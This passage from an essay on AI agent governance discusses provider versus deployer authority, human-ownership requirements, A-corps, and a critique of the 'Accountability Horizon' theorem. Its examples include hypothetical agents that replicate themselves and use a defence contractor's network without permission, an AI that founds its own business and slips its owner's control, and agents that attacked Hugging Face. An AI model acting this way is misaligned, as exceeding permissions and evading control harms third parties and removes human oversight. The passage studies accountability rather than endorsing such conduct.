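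### Who has the last word?

*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) compares two views of who should have the final say. On the first, the provider of the most capable models has final authority because it knows best what its models can do and may detect a catastrophic danger before any customer could. On the second, the organisation deploying the agent decides whether a particular act goes ahead, because it knows its contracts, customers and internal rules, and bears the consequences. Wang objects that the first view risks "authority without consequence", since a provider could rule on acts whose consequences fall on others.

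Wang concludes that providers should control the release of dangerous capabilities and deployers should make the final decision on concrete acts. Wang reads public guidance as mostly supporting this division. Singapore's framework and the voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards institute, lean strongly towards the deployer, whereas EU law gives providers more of the responsibility but also gives deployers duties.

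The division is sensible for the cement order, since a model provider shouldn't decide which cement a builder needs. But Wang's argument relies on the deployer bearing the consequences, and often the deployer doesn't bear them all. Hugging Face, for instance, was neither the provider nor the deployer of the agents that attacked it. A provider can also use its contract to put more of the losses on the deployer, then cite those losses as the reason the deployer should be in charge. Wang works for a company and recommends a governance design from Wang's own earlier work. That design was built to meet some of the criteria in the comparison, such as portability between systems.

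A deployer with final authority over an AI system may not have time to exercise it. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that regulators want the deployer to be responsible, but practitioners find that deployers struggle to oversee every agent and decision. The provider may also change the model without the deployer noticing.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) separates two powers that Wang's comparison tends to treat as one. A customer may decide what an agent is entitled to do, while a vendor keeps it running and can shut it down. Under this proposal, the customer answers for the agent's behaviour while the customer's mandate is in force, and the agent's owner answers if nobody holds a mandate. The vendor would therefore have to answer for an agent that keeps sending orders after the customer has cancelled its subscription.

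### A human owner for every agent

Another proposal would require every agent to have a human owner. Ruan (2026) calls this the Universal Ownership Requirement in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, a blockchain foundation's working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed. Cryptographic records would tie every agent and supporting service to a human who bears ultimate liability. After a breach, the owner could lose a deposit, some reputation or the right to deploy agents.

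Ruan claims this eliminates the diffusion of responsibility. It does ensure there is somebody to ask, but there may be three owners if the cement order passes through a purchasing agent, a price-comparison service and a payment agent. Ruan also wants to protect owners from penalties for flaws in how somebody else defined the task, which is fair but means someone still has to work out who was at fault.

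*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) shows how hard that could be. In its story, set in 2030, a man taps "Yes" when an app offers to speed up his internet connection. The app starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with other companies' models and a crowd-sourced mapping service. Three months later the FBI tells him that his home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

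Arbel and colleagues argue that the law must be able to tie each AI agent's acts to a human, but that this won't be enough, because people can't fully control their agents. They propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. It would hold its own money and computing power, so paying damages would take away resources its AI managers need. The human owners could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. An A-corp would act in law only by presenting a digital certificate. This works for contracts and loans, but an AI system can break into a network without a certificate, so investigators would need another way to trace the intruder, such as finding out who paid for the computing.

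An owner can also disappear. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent may keep running after its owner dies, or that the owner may hide behind anonymous companies. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that sets up its own business, which breaks its original owner's chain of control. Careful programming might not have prevented this. The credentials described in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) would help in some of these cases. They record ownership separately from a temporary permission to act, which the owner can revoke early. A dead owner's agent would therefore lose its permission when it expired, if the services the agent used checked the expiry date.

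### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim that beyond a certain level of autonomy, nobody can assign responsibility properly at all. They model a group of humans and AI agents as a network in which one party's output can influence another's behaviour. For each type of outcome o, a rule gives each party i, human or AI, a share of responsibility ρᵢ. Let κᵢ be the probability that party i could have given the outcome, knowing its own action and what it had observed. Tibebu and Shemtaga set out four axioms for a legitimate rule:

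- Attributability: ρᵢ is above zero only if party i's action affected the probability of the outcome.
- Foreseeability: ρᵢ ≤ κᵢ, so nobody's share exceeds the probability that they could have given the outcome.
- Non-vacuity: at least one party's share reaches some fixed minimum above zero.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

In Tibebu and Shemtaga's model, each AI agent follows a mixture of two policies, one aligned with its human supervisor's policy and one of its own. The agent's executive autonomy, x, is the weight on its own policy. They also define x as the probability that the agent acts outside the human's approval set. Its epistemic autonomy, e, is the fraction of the uncertainty about its beliefs that remains when one knows the supervisor's beliefs. The agent's compound autonomy is the product, xe.

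The theorem needs a feedback loop that includes both humans and AI agents. Let n be the number of parties in the smallest such loop, and a the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in a loop of this kind. No rule can satisfy all four axioms if

a > 1 − 1/n.

The proof starts with an outcome that only members of the loop can affect. Attributability means that only they can have a share. A lemma shows that none of them can predict the outcome with a probability above 1 − a, because part of what the agents do is hidden from everybody else. Foreseeability therefore limits each share to 1 − a, so the shares total at most n(1 − a). Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible if n(1 − a) is less than 1. The proof doesn't use non-vacuity.

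For example, suppose the invoice agent learns from the woman's decisions on unusual bills, a second agent uses its payments to forecast the company's cash, and she uses the forecast to decide on the next bills. The loop has three members, so the threshold is 2/3. If both agents have x = 0.9 and e = 0.8, then a = 0.72, which is above the threshold. Each member can bear at most 28 per cent of the responsibility, so the two agents can bear 56 per cent and the woman 28 per cent, which leaves 16 per cent with nobody.

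An agent that meets the subset requirement can't act outside the approval set, so x = 0. But following the human's rules isn't enough to meet that requirement, because in this model the approval set contains the acts she would have had more than a minimal chance of choosing, not all the acts her rules permit. When the invoice agent split the €1,200 bill, it kept to her rules but did something she would probably never have chosen.

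### Where the theorem goes wrong

The lemma is doubtful. The appendix's bound on what a party can predict includes how often the outcome happens anyway, but the lemma leaves that out. If some supplier gets paid late on 95 per cent of days, the woman can predict a late payment with 95 per cent confidence, even if she doesn't know how either agent works. Her κ is then 0.95, far above the 0.28 that the lemma allows.

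Rare outcomes cause the opposite problem. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger, who dies. He could have given this outcome a probability of only 1/6, so the foreseeability axiom limits his share of the responsibility to a sixth. Nobody else affected the outcome, so the shares can't add up to 1. The axioms therefore contradict each other even without a loop or any AI. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to show that legitimate rules always exist below the threshold, but their argument assumes that the values of κᵢ add up to at least 1, which is false here.

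It is also unclear whether there are any outcomes that only the loop can affect. The proof assumes that people outside the loop cannot change the result, but the directors could change which payments the agent makes by giving it a different supplier list. The measure of autonomy, a, is also odd because it is the lowest value among the agents. Adding one completely obedient agent to the loop reduces a to zero, even if another agent in the loop is highly unpredictable.

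Tibebu and Shemtaga report that all 3,000 randomly generated systems matched the theorem. But they calculated the unassigned responsibility as 1 − n(1 − a), which is above zero exactly when a is above 1 − 1/n, so a mismatch was impossible. They acknowledge that these experiments test only the model's internal consistency, not whether it describes real systems.

### Answering for what nobody could predict

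Unconditional answerability escapes the theorem. If the woman has all the responsibility, her share is 1 and everyone else's is 0. She affects the outcome as a member of the loop, so attributability, non-vacuity and completeness hold, and only foreseeability fails. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider a similar escape, naming one human overseer as responsible, but they warn that this also breaks attributability if the overseer had no effect on the outcome. An employee who signs for an agent she can't influence is in that position.

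If she has a share of the blame, the arrangement is a blank check, and Kiener's objections to blank checks apply. If she has a share of the damages, it amounts to strict liability, and she might stop using agents even where they do more good than harm.

If the operator only has to explain what happened, her burden is much lighter, because the duty doesn't presume that she foresaw anything. The duty also isn't a share of a fixed total, since she, the provider and the site manager can each owe a full explanation, like the engineer and car owner in Kiener's example. Completeness therefore makes little sense for explanations, or for damages that several defendants each owe in full.

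If nobody could have predicted what the loop would do, she can tell the directors why she set it up and how she stopped it, but she may still be unable to explain why it paid a particular bill. They could reasonably tell her to break the loop, for example by having the invoice agent learn from her decisions once a month, after she has reviewed them. Tibebu and Shemtaga similarly suggest keeping AI agents from adapting to their human reviewers within the same round of decisions, which is good advice even if their theorem fails.
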